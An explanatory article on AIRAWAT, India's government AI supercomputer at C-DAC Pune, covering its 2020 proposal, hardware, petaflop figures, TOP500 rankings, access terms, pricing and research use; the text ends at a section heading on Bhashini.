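# AIRAWAT, India's national AI supercomputer at C-DAC Pune

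## The 2020 proposal for a national AI computer

AIRAWAT is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence work in Pune, in western India. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, runs it, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) funds it. I-STEM's *AIRAWAT PoC*, the machine's entry in India's register of shared research equipment, lists the same institution and funder. "PoC" stands for "proof of concept", a trial version of something larger. In May 2023 the machine ranked 75th on the main world list of supercomputers, according to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal.

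The plan came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, which set it out most fully in a January 2020 approach paper, *AIRAWAT*. NITI Aayog wanted one large public computer that researchers, students, start-ups and government bodies anywhere in India could use over a network.

MeitY makes, carries out and reviews national policy on information technology, according to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology (2022). C-DAC works under the ministry and also designs supercomputers for other institutions, including one at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, described in IISc's *Param Pravega*. That machine belongs to the National Supercomputing Mission, which the government launched in April 2015 with about Rs 4,500 crore (45 billion rupees) to put supercomputers into research institutions. MeitY and the Department of Science and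 Technology jointly steer the mission, and C-DAC and IISc carry it out. By September 2026 they had installed 40 machines, according to a report by the news agency IANS, *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

### GPUs, petaflops and the TOP500 list

AIRAWAT is a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for games and 3D graphics, which require the same simple calculation on many points at once. Training a neural network also involves many simple calculations that can run at the same time. The training process repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error, and slightly changes the network's many adjustable values, called weights, to reduce it. Most of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be divided efficiently among thousands of small processors.

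In a GPU cluster, each server, or node, has several GPUs, and a fast network connects the nodes so that many of them can work on one job. Japan's ABCI, one of two foreign machines that NITI Aayog took as models, has 1,088 nodes with four GPUs each, or 4,352 GPUs in all.

Supercomputers built for scientific simulation are also clusters, but simulations mostly write results to storage, while AI training mostly reads data from it. Training passes the same dataset through the network many times in random order, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Using the trained model on new data is called inference.

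Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflops. One petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the world's 500 fastest computers by a test called LINPACK, in which the machine solves a dense system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. A machine's Rmax is the speed it reaches on this test, and its Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, the speed it would reach if its chips never had to wait for data.

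AI petaflops are counted differently. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so GPUs have special circuits that work on shorter numbers, often of 16 bits, and process far more of them each second. The resulting figure is normally a theoretical peak, and the TOP500 ranking does not use it. For example, ABCI had an Rmax of 19.9 petaflops and an Rpeak of 32.6 on the November 2019 list, while Fujitsu, which built it, rated it at 550 petaflops, 525 of them from the 16-bit circuits.

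### India's position in 2019

The finance minister's 2018 budget speech gave NITI Aayog its mandate. Its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence followed that June and recommended a shared AI computer called AIRAWAT. The approach paper was meant to be the first in a series that would turn such recommendations into detailed plans.

NITI Aayog began its diagnosis with the TOP500 list of November 2019, on which China had 228 machines, the United States 117 and Japan 29. India had two, Pratyush in 57th place and Mihir in 100th. It had had five eighteen months earlier, but the number fell because the speed needed for a place on the list rose from 716 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) to 1,142. India's third-fastest system, at 1,123 teraflops, just missed the list.

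Who could use India's existing supercomputers, and for what, was a better indication of its capacity for AI than a LINPACK ranking. NITI Aayog reported that the machines were full and that their owners had built them for particular purposes, such as weather modelling, and could not readily upgrade them for AI. They were also in top-tier institutes and government establishments, where start-ups and smaller colleges could not use them. The National Supercomputing Mission planned to install more than 70 facilities, but for simulation, with "no focus on AI infrastructure". The most ambitious AI machine then in preparation, at a government electronics institute in Delhi, would have 5 petaflops. MeghRaj, the government's cloud, ran on ordinary processors and, in NITI Aayog's judgement, could not take GPUs.

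The paper gives no utilisation figures or waiting times to support the claim that the machines were full, and parts of its account were soon out of date. The National Supercomputing Mission itself paid for PARAM Siddhi-AI, a GPU cluster that C-DAC set up in 2020. By August 2024 the government was also offering AI services on MeghRaj, with 7 AI petaflops in Delhi and 5 in Kolkata, according to a written answer to Parliament, MeitY's *Adoption and Development of Artificial Intelligence under PPP Model* (2024).

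### Four options and the case against public cloud

NITI Aayog compared four ways of supplying the missing computing power. It ruled out using the existing supercomputers because they were full and unsuited to the work. The second option was to build smaller facilities around the country, which was roughly what India was already doing. NITI Aayog thought these adequate only for small-scale research. Pooling them for a large project would take a great deal of administration, and each site would have to pay for its own data centre and support staff.

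The remaining options were public cloud, which meant renting time on machines owned by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or one new central facility. NITI Aayog called the cloud services efficient and accepted that they suited small, pay-as-you-go jobs. But it objected that users would have to hand their data to an outside company, that India had no clear policy on the security and privacy of such data, and that the cost of moving large datasets in and out was high and hard to predict. It also wanted India to learn how to build such facilities, which the country would not learn by renting.

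The central facility was preferred on the same points. Data would stay in public hands, and traffic could run over the National Knowledge Network, the government's existing high-speed network for universities and laboratories. Many users sharing one machine would keep it busy, and it could run both small experiments and projects too large for any single institute.

Scale is the best of these arguments, since a pooled machine can lend one team hundreds of GPUs for a few weeks, which twenty small machines can't do. The case against public cloud is weaker, mainly because NITI Aayog never compared the cost of renting GPUs with the cost of owning them. The paper gives no hourly rate for a rented GPU and no cost estimate for AIRAWAT, which NITI Aayog expected open bidding to reveal. The only construction budget it includes is the 172 million dollars for ABCI, which covered a prototype, the full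 machine and a data centre. A central computer also doesn't solve the bandwidth problem, because users still have to send their data to it, and NITI Aayog conceded that the National Knowledge Network might need an upgrade to cope. The government could have written the missing privacy policy itself. It later took a more favourable view of the cloud, and from August 2024 its IndiaAI Mission sought AI cloud services from outside providers, according to MeitY's *Empanelment of AI services on cloud* (2025).

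On ownership, NITI Aayog reasoned that the state should pay for the machine because it needed a large investment that nobody could recover and would serve innovation generally. The model was the Unified Payments Interface, India's public system for instant bank transfers, which had started with 12 banks in 2016 and had 143 by the time of the paper. The comparison is limited because a payment system can add a user at almost no cost, whereas an hour on a GPU goes to only one user, so a public computer needs rules about who gets it.

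### Specifications and terms

NITI Aayog proposed a capacity of "more than 100 peta flops". In the same sentence it explained an "AI flop" as a measure of how fast a computer performs neural-network operations, so the figure almost certainly means AI petaflops. It promised that this would exceed India's top 20 supercomputers combined and put the country "at par with the likes of Europe and Japan".

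Both comparisons are weak. The paper lists 64-bit speeds for the Indian machines, and the five fastest have a combined Rpeak of about 10 petaflops. A machine of 100 AI petaflops with the same ratio of 64-bit to AI speed as ABCI would have a 64-bit peak of 6 or 7 petaflops. It might well have been faster than the Indian machines at AI work, but the paper has no AI figures for them. It would also have had less than a fifth of ABCI's 550 AI petaflops.

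NITI Aayog also wanted the machine to serve many users at once and divide its resources among them as demand changed. It should come with the standard machine-learning software and storage for several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, and be energy-efficient enough to rank among the world's greenest supercomputers.

Users were to access AIRAWAT over the National Knowledge Network, as they would a commercial cloud. Users of traditional supercomputers usually log in over a private network and have to be comfortable with system-level commands. Those machines also lack the tools that let cloud customers get more capacity on request. ABCI already offered its capacity as a cloud service, and C-DAC was moving toward doing the same.

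NITI Aayog proposed that top-tier educational institutions compete to host the machine, with the winner providing land, a building and staff. An open tender would select a system integrator, a company that designs the whole installation and brings in the suppliers, much as Fujitsu had built the machine in Japan. The integrator would also maintain and upgrade the system.

An inter-ministerial task force would oversee both. It would approve the access policy, large projects and prices for non-research use, and appoint a separate body to monitor performance. A dean or senior professor of the host institution would approve smaller projects, and a chief operating officer would run the facility day to day. NITI Aayog wanted the task force set up at once and the facility built within six months of the money being approved. It suggested that the money might come as a supplement to the National Supercomputing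 Mission's budget.

### The request for Rs 7,500 crore

NITI Aayog had asked for money well before the approach paper. Analytics India Magazine's *NITI Aayog Urgest Govt To Invest ₹7,500 Crore In New Cloud Platform* reports a request for Rs 7,500 crore (75 billion rupees) over three years, in a note that NITI Aayog had circulated for the finance ministry's expenditure committee. The request was two-thirds more than the total outlay of the National Supercomputing Mission.

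Besides paying for AIRAWAT, the money was to set up five centres of research excellence and 20 centres for "transformational AI", Entrepreneur reported, citing the Economic Times. Neither report gives a separate figure for AIRAWAT.

In September 2019, Roychoudhury and Alawadhi's *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* described a "long-standing tiff" between NITI Aayog and MeitY over which of them would lead the programme. MeitY had a much smaller plan, worth Rs 400 crore, for a national AI portal, applications, and proofs of concept in health and education. The government set up a committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to remove the duplication, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission*.

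MeitY won the right to implement the AI mission, with NITI Aayog helping with planning and support, according to a 2020 Economic Times report reprinted by Communications Today as *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. The expenditure committee had already cleared NITI Aayog's proposal at Rs 7,000 crore, but officials told the newspaper that MeitY was drafting a new one, with a budget "close" to that sum, and that a note to the Cabinet would follow.

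### From proposal to proof of concept

MeitY then funded the AIRAWAT proof of concept, which C-DAC built in Pune. No public document appears to record or explain the decision to start with a proof of concept. In an August 2024 answer to Parliament, MeitY said it had begun the project with C-DAC but gave no date or reason, which is typical of the official accounts. An April 2025 backgrounder from PIB, the state press office, presents the proof of concept as the first stage of a machine that can be expanded. The choice may partly reflect MeitY's habits, since its own Rs 400 crore plan had already relied on proofs of concept, but that is a guess.

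On paper, the trial version was larger than the original proposal. MeitY puts it at 200 AI petaflops, twice NITI Aayog's minimum, and at 410 together with PARAM Siddhi-AI. PARAM Siddhi-AI, which accounts for more than half of that total, came from the National Supercomputing Mission, the programme NITI Aayog had faulted for neglecting AI. The intended users hardly changed. Digital India's project page, *POC for AI Research Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination (AIRAWAT)*, lists research laboratories, innovation hubs, industry and start-ups, all on the National Knowledge Network, and calls the machine a "common computational cloud platform".

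Less of the proposed institutional design was followed. NITI Aayog had wanted an academic host, but C-DAC is MeitY's own research body, and there is no sign that anyone held a competition. The official accounts also mention no inter-ministerial task force in charge of the machine. Without the date of the financial approval, it is impossible to tell whether C-DAC met the six-month target. The world ranking came 40 months after the approach paper.

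NITI Aayog expanded AIRAWAT as "AI Research, Analytics and knoWledge Assimilation platform". MeitY, which funds C-DAC, uses "AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination Platform" for the same project, which leaves the acronym's last A without a matching initial. The ministry has not explained the change. In the same sentence that gave Parliament the new name, it still described the platform's purpose as "AI research and knowledge assimilation".

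## The hardware and its measured speed

### Two systems in one cluster

AIRAWAT-PSAI, the machine on the TOP500 list, combines two systems that C-DAC installed about three years apart. PSAI is short for PARAM Siddhi-AI, the 2020 cluster, which has 42 nodes and 336 GPUs. The AIRAWAT proof of concept added 40 nodes of the same model, with 320 GPUs, for a total of 82 nodes and 656 GPUs. More than half of the hardware behind the 2023 ranking was therefore already running in 2020. The names are easy to confuse. For example, the National Supercomputing Mission's *PARAM Siddhi-AI* first describes the 42 older nodes, then gives the specifications of all 82 under the same title.

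The National Supercomputing Mission paid for PARAM Siddhi-AI, and the French company Bull supplied it. C-DAC conceived the system and the Department of Science and Technology supported its development, according to Governance Now's *India’s AI supercomputer Param Siddhi makes mark on global stage* (2020). MeitY paid for the proof of concept, which the Indian server maker Netweb installed. In the prospectus for its July 2023 stock-market listing, Netweb Technologies described AIRAWAT as its own supercomputer, and TOP500 credits the company with the whole cluster, although Bull supplied the larger part and NVIDIA made the servers in both parts.

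Neither I-STEM's entry nor Digital India's project page gives the cost of the proof of concept, and the government does not appear to have published it elsewhere. So it is still impossible to compare the cost of owning GPUs with the cost of renting them, a comparison NITI Aayog left out of its paper.

### Nodes, network and storage

Each node is an NVIDIA DGX A100, a server with eight A100 GPUs, two 64-core AMD processors, 1 terabyte of main memory and 14 terabytes of local storage. AIRAWAT has 10,496 physical processor cores in total. The National Supercomputing Mission gives the number as 20,992, counting each core twice because it can run two streams of instructions at once.

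The memory on the GPUs matters more for AI. Each GPU has 40 gigabytes, for a total of about 26 terabytes across the machine. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, or weight, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 112 gigabytes. That would nearly fill three GPUs before counting the data passing through the model, so even a fairly small language model has to be spread over several GPUs, which then exchange results constantly.

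Inside a node, those exchanges run over NVIDIA's own links, at 300 gigabytes a second in each direction for each GPU. Between nodes, they run over InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers. Each node has 1.6 terabits a second of InfiniBand capacity, or 25 gigabytes a second for each GPU. This is a twelfth of the speed inside the node, so programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic within a node. The main switch has 800 ports, enough to give each of the 656 GPUs its own connection. A separate set of switches with 400 ports carries data from storage.

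The shared storage holds 10.5 pebibytes, or nearly 12 million gigabytes, and can deliver 250 gigabytes a second. At that rate the cluster could read a 100-terabyte collection of images in under seven minutes. According to nasscom's *Access to High Performance AI Computing (HPAIC)* (2024), a guide for start-ups from India's technology industry association, the storage runs on Lustre, a file system that spreads files over many disks so that many nodes can read them at once. Netweb Technologies may also have supplied the storage, since its timeline for investors lists an order for 10,500 terabytes of storage from an unnamed research organisation under MeitY.

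The proof of concept also includes ordinary cloud servers, though I-STEM doesn't say how many. They are from Netweb's Tyrone range, run cloud software from Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, and have 5 pebibytes of storage. This storage is probably separate from the 10.5 pebibytes, because it includes object storage, in which programs fetch each item by an identifier, as on commercial clouds. The machine's speed ratings cover only the 82 GPU nodes, not the cloud servers.

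### How the official figure reaches 410 AI petaflops

In 2023, MeitY described its total of 410 AI petaflops as "mixed precision", according to the news site OpenGov Asia. In mixed precision, the GPU multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in a longer format.

The total follows from the chip's specifications. According to NVIDIA (2020), an A100 has a peak of 312 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or 624 teraflops with a feature called structured sparsity. Multiplying 656 GPUs by 624 teraflops gives 409 petaflops, which the ministry rounded up.

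Structured sparsity works only on a network in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The GPU stores only the remaining weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. This halves both the number of operations and the time they take, but the 624-teraflop figure includes the skipped operations.

The sparsity feature suits inference, when the weights no longer change. NVIDIA recommended training the network normally, setting the less important weights to zero in the required pattern, and then training the rest a little more to recover any lost accuracy. Using sparsity to speed up training was still a research problem when the chip came out. For "dense" work, which includes most training, the machine's peak is 656 × 312 teraflops, or about 205 AI petaflops.

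NITI Aayog's original plan proposed a minimum of 100 AI petaflops before NVIDIA introduced sparsity, so that figure must have meant dense operations. The proof of concept has 99.8 dense AI petaflops, almost exactly the proposed minimum rather than twice as much. The GPUs in Japan's ABCI don't support sparsity, so its 550 AI petaflops should be compared with AIRAWAT-PSAI's dense figure of 205.

### The 64-bit peak

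The 64-bit peak includes the AMD processors as well as the GPUs. An A100 can do 19.5 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so 656 of them contribute 12.79 petaflops. Each AMD processor has 64 cores running at 2.25 GHz, and each core can do 16 operations per cycle, which gives 2.304 teraflops per processor. The 164 processors therefore add 0.38 petaflops. The total of 13.17 petaflops matches the Rpeak in TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* to the last published digit.

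nasscom's guide has 13.77 petaflops instead. Nothing in the hardware accounts for the extra 0.6, and the guide describes the same 82 nodes, so this is most likely a typing error.

TOP500's figure of 81,344 "cores" for AIRAWAT combines processor cores with GPU multiprocessors, the main processing units of a GPU. Each node has 128 processor cores and eight GPUs with 108 multiprocessors each, for a total of 992. Comparing the TOP500 figure with the core count of a machine that has no GPUs would be misleading.

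The same arithmetic gives the peaks of the two halves:

| | PARAM Siddhi-AI | AIRAWAT PoC | AIRAWAT-PSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 42 | 40 | 82 |
| GPUs | 336 | 320 | 656 |
| AI petaflops, with sparsity | 210 | 200 | 409 |
| AI petaflops, dense | 105 | 100 | 205 |
| 64-bit peak, petaflops | 6.75 | 6.42 | 13.17 |
| LINPACK result (Rmax), petaflops | 4.62 | no separate result | 8.50 |

### The LINPACK result

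AIRAWAT-PSAI reached 8.5 petaflops on LINPACK, 64.5% of its theoretical peak. That is respectable for this hardware. Sweden's Berzelius, which has 60 nodes of the same type, reached 54% of its peak, based on TOP500 (2026) figures.

PARAM Siddhi-AI on its own reached 4.62 petaflops, or 88% of its listed peak of 5.27, but this percentage isn't directly comparable with the joined machine's because the two peaks rest on different assumptions. The Rpeak in TOP500's *PARAM Siddhi-AI* works out at 15.1 teraflops per GPU, compared with 19.5 for the joined machine. Whoever submitted the earlier entry probably assumed a lower clock speed. At 19.5 teraflops per GPU, the older system's peak is 6.75 petaflops, the figure that the National Supercomputing Mission gives, and its share of peak drops to 68%. Joining the systems therefore reduced efficiency only slightly, since 95% more GPUs produced 84% more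 speed.

The benchmark shows that all 82 nodes can work on one problem, which requires a sound network and well-matched software, but it is a short test compared with AI training. The system of equations had about 1.6 million unknowns, and solving it takes roughly 2.7 × 10^18 operations, so at 8.5 petaflops the run would have lasted a little over five minutes. A large training job runs for days or weeks, during which nodes fail and the storage has to keep up.

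LINPACK also doesn't use the 16-bit circuits. Arka, a weather and climate machine at the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, has no GPUs, yet it scored 8.28 petaflops and ranked only eight places below AIRAWAT in June 2026. AIRAWAT is much faster for training neural networks. Arka's peak speed roughly doubles with 32-bit numbers, to about 21 petaflops, but AIRAWAT's dense 16-bit peak is almost ten times that.

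A version of LINPACK called HPL-MxP uses low-precision arithmetic. The American machine El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) on HPL-MxP, compared with 1.809 on LINPACK, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report. Machines can also rank differently on the two tests, as Frontier is ahead of Aurora on LINPACK but slightly behind it on HPL-MxP. C-DAC does not appear to have published an HPL-MxP result for AIRAWAT, so the figure of 410 AI petaflops remains a calculation rather than a measurement.

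TOP500 lists no power consumption for AIRAWAT, so nobody outside C-DAC can check whether it would rank among the world's greenest supercomputers, as NITI Aayog had wanted. It is probably far more efficient than Arka, which draws 2,017 kilowatts. LANTA, a Thai machine with A100 GPUs and a score of 8.15 petaflops, draws 310 kilowatts.

### The ranking since 2023

AIRAWAT-PSAI has kept the same score since it entered the list, and its rank has fallen every time.

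| TOP500 list | AIRAWAT-PSAI | PARAM Siddhi-AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 75 | 131 |
| November 2023 | 90 | 162 |
| June 2024 | 110 | 185 |
| November 2024 | 136 | not listed |
| June 2025 | 162 | not listed |
| November 2025 | 188 | not listed |
| June 2026 | 211 | not listed |

TOP500's page for C-DAC ranks AIRAWAT 89th in November 2023, but its page for the machine ranks it 90th. Governance Now reported that PARAM Siddhi-AI ranked 63rd in November 2020, but TOP500 now lists it as 62nd for that month. Small corrections to the lists after publication would explain both differences.

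PARAM Siddhi-AI kept its own entry on three lists after it had become part of the larger machine. Its 336 GPUs were counted twice until November 2024, so India appeared to have one more large system than it did.

AIRAWAT-PSAI's rank has fallen because other owners keep adding faster computers, not because the machine has deteriorated. PARAM Siddhi-AI had already fallen from 62nd to 120th in two years with an unchanged score. AIRAWAT-PSAI is 84% faster than PARAM Siddhi-AI but entered the list 13 places lower than that system had in 2020.

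Only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Even so, the speed needed for a place on the list rose from 2.66 to 2.85 petaflops in six months, and the top 100 now starts at 22.74 petaflops, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). AIRAWAT would need 2.7 times its present score to return to the top 100.

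If AIRAWAT's score was unchanged, it probably ranked somewhere between 214th and 234th on that list. This is a rough estimate based on how far two other Indian machines fell from June to November. According to TOP500, Shakti Cloud, near the top, fell three places, and PARAM Rudra-103, a C-DAC machine with 4.48 petaflops, fell 23, from 318th to 341st.

### Faster machines in India

AIRAWAT is no longer the fastest Indian system on the TOP500 list. Shakti Cloud, which the private company Yotta runs in Mumbai, entered the list in 28th place in November 2025, according to TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited*. It scored 84.31 petaflops, ten times AIRAWAT's score. Its core count implies 2,016 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, the generation after the A100. By November 2026 it had fallen to 35th.

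In June 2026 AIRAWAT ranked just ahead of three other Indian government machines. Arka was 219th, PARAM Rudra-104, another C-DAC system, was 245th with 7.03 petaflops, and Arunika, a weather forecasting machine, was 274th.

The list very likely omits some faster Indian clusters. Owners have to run LINPACK and submit the result, and a company that rents out GPUs has little reason to take them away from customers for that. A minister told Parliament that more than 38,000 GPUs were available through the IndiaAI Mission's portal, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*. That is 58 times as many as AIRAWAT has, although they belong to several providers and do not form one machine. On Shakti Cloud's figures, about 200 H100s would match AIRAWAT's LINPACK score, and it would be surprising if no unlisted cluster were that large.

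MeitY's 2023 announcement said 75th place made India a leading nation in AI supercomputing. The ranking didn't support that claim even then, because 74 machines were faster and LINPACK doesn't measure AI work.

### How long a training run would take

Suppose C-DAC gave all 656 GPUs to one team to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to run the text through the model and four to calculate how each parameter should change. The total is 4.2 × 10^22 operations.

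No training run reaches the theoretical peak, since GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A well-tuned run on AIRAWAT might achieve 40% of the dense peak. That is about 82 petaflops, or 7 × 10^21 operations a day. At that speed, the training would take about six days, or about 94,000 GPU hours (one GPU used for one hour). At 30% of the peak, it would take eight days.

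Neither published speed would have predicted this. Dividing the work by 410 AI petaflops gives a little over one day, and dividing it by the LINPACK score gives 57 days.

On a single node, the same job would take 16 months at the same efficiency, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. NITI Aayog made this practical case for a large shared machine in 2020. The six-day figure holds only if nothing breaks and no one else is using the machine. A team with a quarter of the GPUs would need about 24 days.

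AIRAWAT is too slow to train the largest models in a practical amount of time. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take AIRAWAT about 39 years. Developers can train strong models with less, but even a run a tenth as large would occupy the entire machine for nearly four years.

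## Who uses the machine and for what

### Getting an account

C-DAC divides the machine's 656 GPUs among many users, so a team will rarely have all of them to itself. Each team has to apply for time, and nasscom's October 2024 guide for start-ups covers each step. nasscom wrote it for entrants in a competition for open-source generative AI, under a partnership that C-DAC and the Telangana state government started in April 2023.

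Applicants fill in a form on C-DAC's website. They name everyone who will log in, describe the project and its likely benefits to C-DAC (publications, for example), and estimate how much GPU time they need. nasscom tells start-ups to read "project" as "product" throughout the form, which suggests that C-DAC designed it for researchers. nasscom, the state's AI programme and C-DAC check each application. They grant access on a first-come, first-served basis and expect to reply in seven to ten days.

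Approved users connect to C-DAC's internal network through an encrypted virtual private network (VPN), then log in through SSH, which lets them type commands on a distant computer. To run anything on the GPUs, they submit a job to SLURM, a scheduler that many supercomputers use, and state how many GPUs the job needs and for how long. SLURM queues the job until enough of the machine is free.

C-DAC set up access to the GPU nodes more like a traditional supercomputer login than the cloud-style access NITI Aayog had wanted. Jobs wait in a queue, which works well for training a model, since training eventually finishes, but poorly for a start-up that needs to keep a chatbot running for its customers. The cloud servers in the proof of concept may be able to host such services, but nasscom's guide doesn't mention them.

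In its guide, nasscom suggests uploading large files to a site such as GitHub and downloading them from there to the cluster. This also fits poorly with the original plan, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and NITI Aayog had wanted to keep users' data away from outside companies.

Registered users submit a project proposal through the IndiaAI Mission's portal, but requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours get automatic approval, according to IndiaAI.

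### What GPU time costs

Start-ups in the nasscom scheme got 500 free GPU hours to use within six months of receiving access. That is enough to run one eight-GPU node for 62.5 hours. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a start-up could train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5 billion tokens, half a percent of the trillion in that example. It could use the hours to adapt an existing model or test an idea, but not to build a language model of that size from scratch.

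Once the free hours ran out or expired, these prices applied:

| Arrangement | Price per GPU hour | Total for one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by the hour | Rs 160 | depends on use |
| 1-month reservation | Rs 96 | Rs 70,080 |
| 3-month reservation | Rs 92.80 | Rs 203,232 |
| 6-month reservation | Rs 88 | Rs 385,440 |
| 12-month reservation | Rs 80 | Rs 700,800 |

The totals cover every hour of the period, even when the GPU is idle. A 12-month reservation therefore saves money only if the GPU is busy more than half the time, and a one-month reservation only if it is busy more than 60% of the time. Storage cost another Rs 350 a month per terabyte. Universities, government research bodies and state-owned companies paid the same rates as start-ups. At Rs 160 an hour, the 94,000 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about Rs 1.5 crore (15 million rupees).

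These prices may be out of date. The National Supercomputing Mission's July 2025 rules on accounts and allocation have a separate charging policy for PARAM Siddhi-AI, which includes a charge for A100 GPUs and a registration charge that nasscom's guide doesn't mention.

### The count of 1,400 users

As of 2026, C-DAC counts more than 1,400 users from over 250 institutions, including more than 100 start-ups. The figures come from an article by its director general, E. Magesh, in Elets eGov, a magazine on digital government. He describes these users as part of the AIRAWAT-PSAI "community" but doesn't explain whether that means everyone who has ever had an account or only people who have run something recently.

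The count also mixes people, such as researchers, with organisations, such as start-ups. nasscom strongly suggested that each start-up request at least two accounts besides that of its main contact, so one small company could easily add three users. Magesh's list of the groups that the platform connects is also doubtful evidence. It includes Centres of Research Excellence and Indian Centres for Transformational AI, which NITI Aayog had planned alongside AIRAWAT and which may be intended rather than actual users.

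Even an accurate count of accounts would be a poor measure of how busy the machine is, because dormant accounts use no GPU time and active ones vary widely in how much they use. The machine's 656 GPUs supply about 5.7 million GPU hours a year if they run continuously. If 100 start-ups each used all 500 of their free hours, they would use 50,000 GPU hours, or a little over three days of the whole machine's time. A single team training a 7-billion-parameter model would use almost twice that.

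GPU hours delivered and utilisation, the share of the machine in use, would be much better measures. C-DAC has published utilisation figures for PARAM Utkarsh, another of its computers. Jobs occupied 84% of that machine on 22 December 2023, 27% four days later, and 49% on average over the week, according to C-DAC's *Current CPU Usage*. Christmas week is a poor guide to the rest of the year, but the table lets outsiders see the idle time. A newer government-funded machine at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras has had over 80% utilisation since it started running in May 2025, according to DT Next's *Param Shakti*.

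Magesh gives neither measure for AIRAWAT. C-DAC probably has the data, since SLURM can log every job and the National Supercomputing Mission's page on PARAM Siddhi-AI refers to a usage report. Utilisation figures would still need careful reading, because a job can reserve eight GPUs and use only one.

The government has also published output figures for the National Supercomputing Mission as a whole. In February 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that researchers had completed over 10 million jobs on the mission's machines and published more than 1,500 papers (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The accompanying list of machines includes PARAM Siddhi-AI, but its share of either total is not clear. Jobs can also vary widely in size, from a one-minute test to a week-long training run.

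### What research papers reveal

At the end of a paper, researchers usually thank the owner of the computer they used. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used these acknowledgements to trace supercomputer use across the scientific literature, because there is no standard way to cite a machine. Acknowledgements can link a result to a particular computer, which a user count can't do. But they rarely include the number of GPU hours, and they leave out most corporate work because companies often publish nothing.

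Three papers on Indian languages credit PARAM Siddhi-AI, the older half of AIRAWAT-PSAI. Two are from AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras. The first, *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022), introduced IndicBERT v2, a model for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions about it. The researchers collected 20.9 billion tokens of text in 24 languages, mostly from news sites, and built a benchmark of nine tasks. Versions of IndicBERT v2 beat the existing models on seven of them, but one existing model, MuRIL, scored higher at recognising paraphrases and picking out names.

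The main training run for IndicBERT v2 probably took place on Google's AI chips (TPUs), not at C-DAC. Doddapaneni and colleagues thank Google for free use of the TPUs "for pretraining our models", but they thank C-DAC for compute time without naming the step. The team may have used PARAM Siddhi-AI for the later stages, which included fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They fine-tuned each model in the comparison separately for almost every task.

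PARAM Siddhi-AI could also have handled the pretraining. IndicBERT v2 has only 278 million parameters, and by the usual rule of thumb, one pass through its text would take about 80 GPU hours on A100s. Even dozens of passes would take the full cluster only hours, so the use of Google's chips is not evidence that C-DAC's machine was too small. The team may have used free computing wherever it was available.

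AI4Bharat's speech-recognition work has a stronger link to the machine. In *Vistaar*, Bhogale, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Whisper, an OpenAI speech model that performed poorly on Indian languages. They trained a separate copy for each of 12 languages, using 10,700 hours of recordings in total, and called the resulting models IndicWhisper. IndicWhisper made the fewest errors on 39 of the 59 combinations of language and type of speech they tested, from studio readings to phone calls. In Hindi it got 13.6% of words wrong on average, compared with 20% for Microsoft's commercial service and 23.9% for Google's. It still got nearly half the words wrong in Sanskrit, where AI4Bharat's previous model did better.

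Bhogale and colleagues thank C-DAC for "multiple GPU nodes" on PARAM Siddhi-AI. They also paid for some cloud computing with a philanthropic grant, but don't say how much of the work ran on each. Multiple nodes would have suited the project because its 12 separate models can train at the same time. By the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, each model needs about 12 gigabytes of GPU memory before counting the audio, so it fits on a single A100.

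The third paper, from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, is *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues, 2025). It presents COMTAIL, a set of models that score the quality of machine translations. The team collected about a million ratings from 275 people and trained the models to predict them for 13 Indian languages. Their best version works without a human reference translation. Its scores had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.54 with the human ratings, compared with 0.43 for the best existing model of that type. Ignoring ties, this means it ranked 77% of translation pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with about 72% for the existing model.

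C-DAC's machine ran only "some of the model training experiments" for COMTAIL. Ahsan and colleagues trained another group of models, based on Meta's Llama, on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. They limited these experiments to their own dataset because of "compute constraints". The paper doesn't explain why a team with access to a national supercomputer was still short of computing power. The allocation may have been small or the queue long, or the team may have found a card in its own lab easier to use.

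### The link to Bhashini

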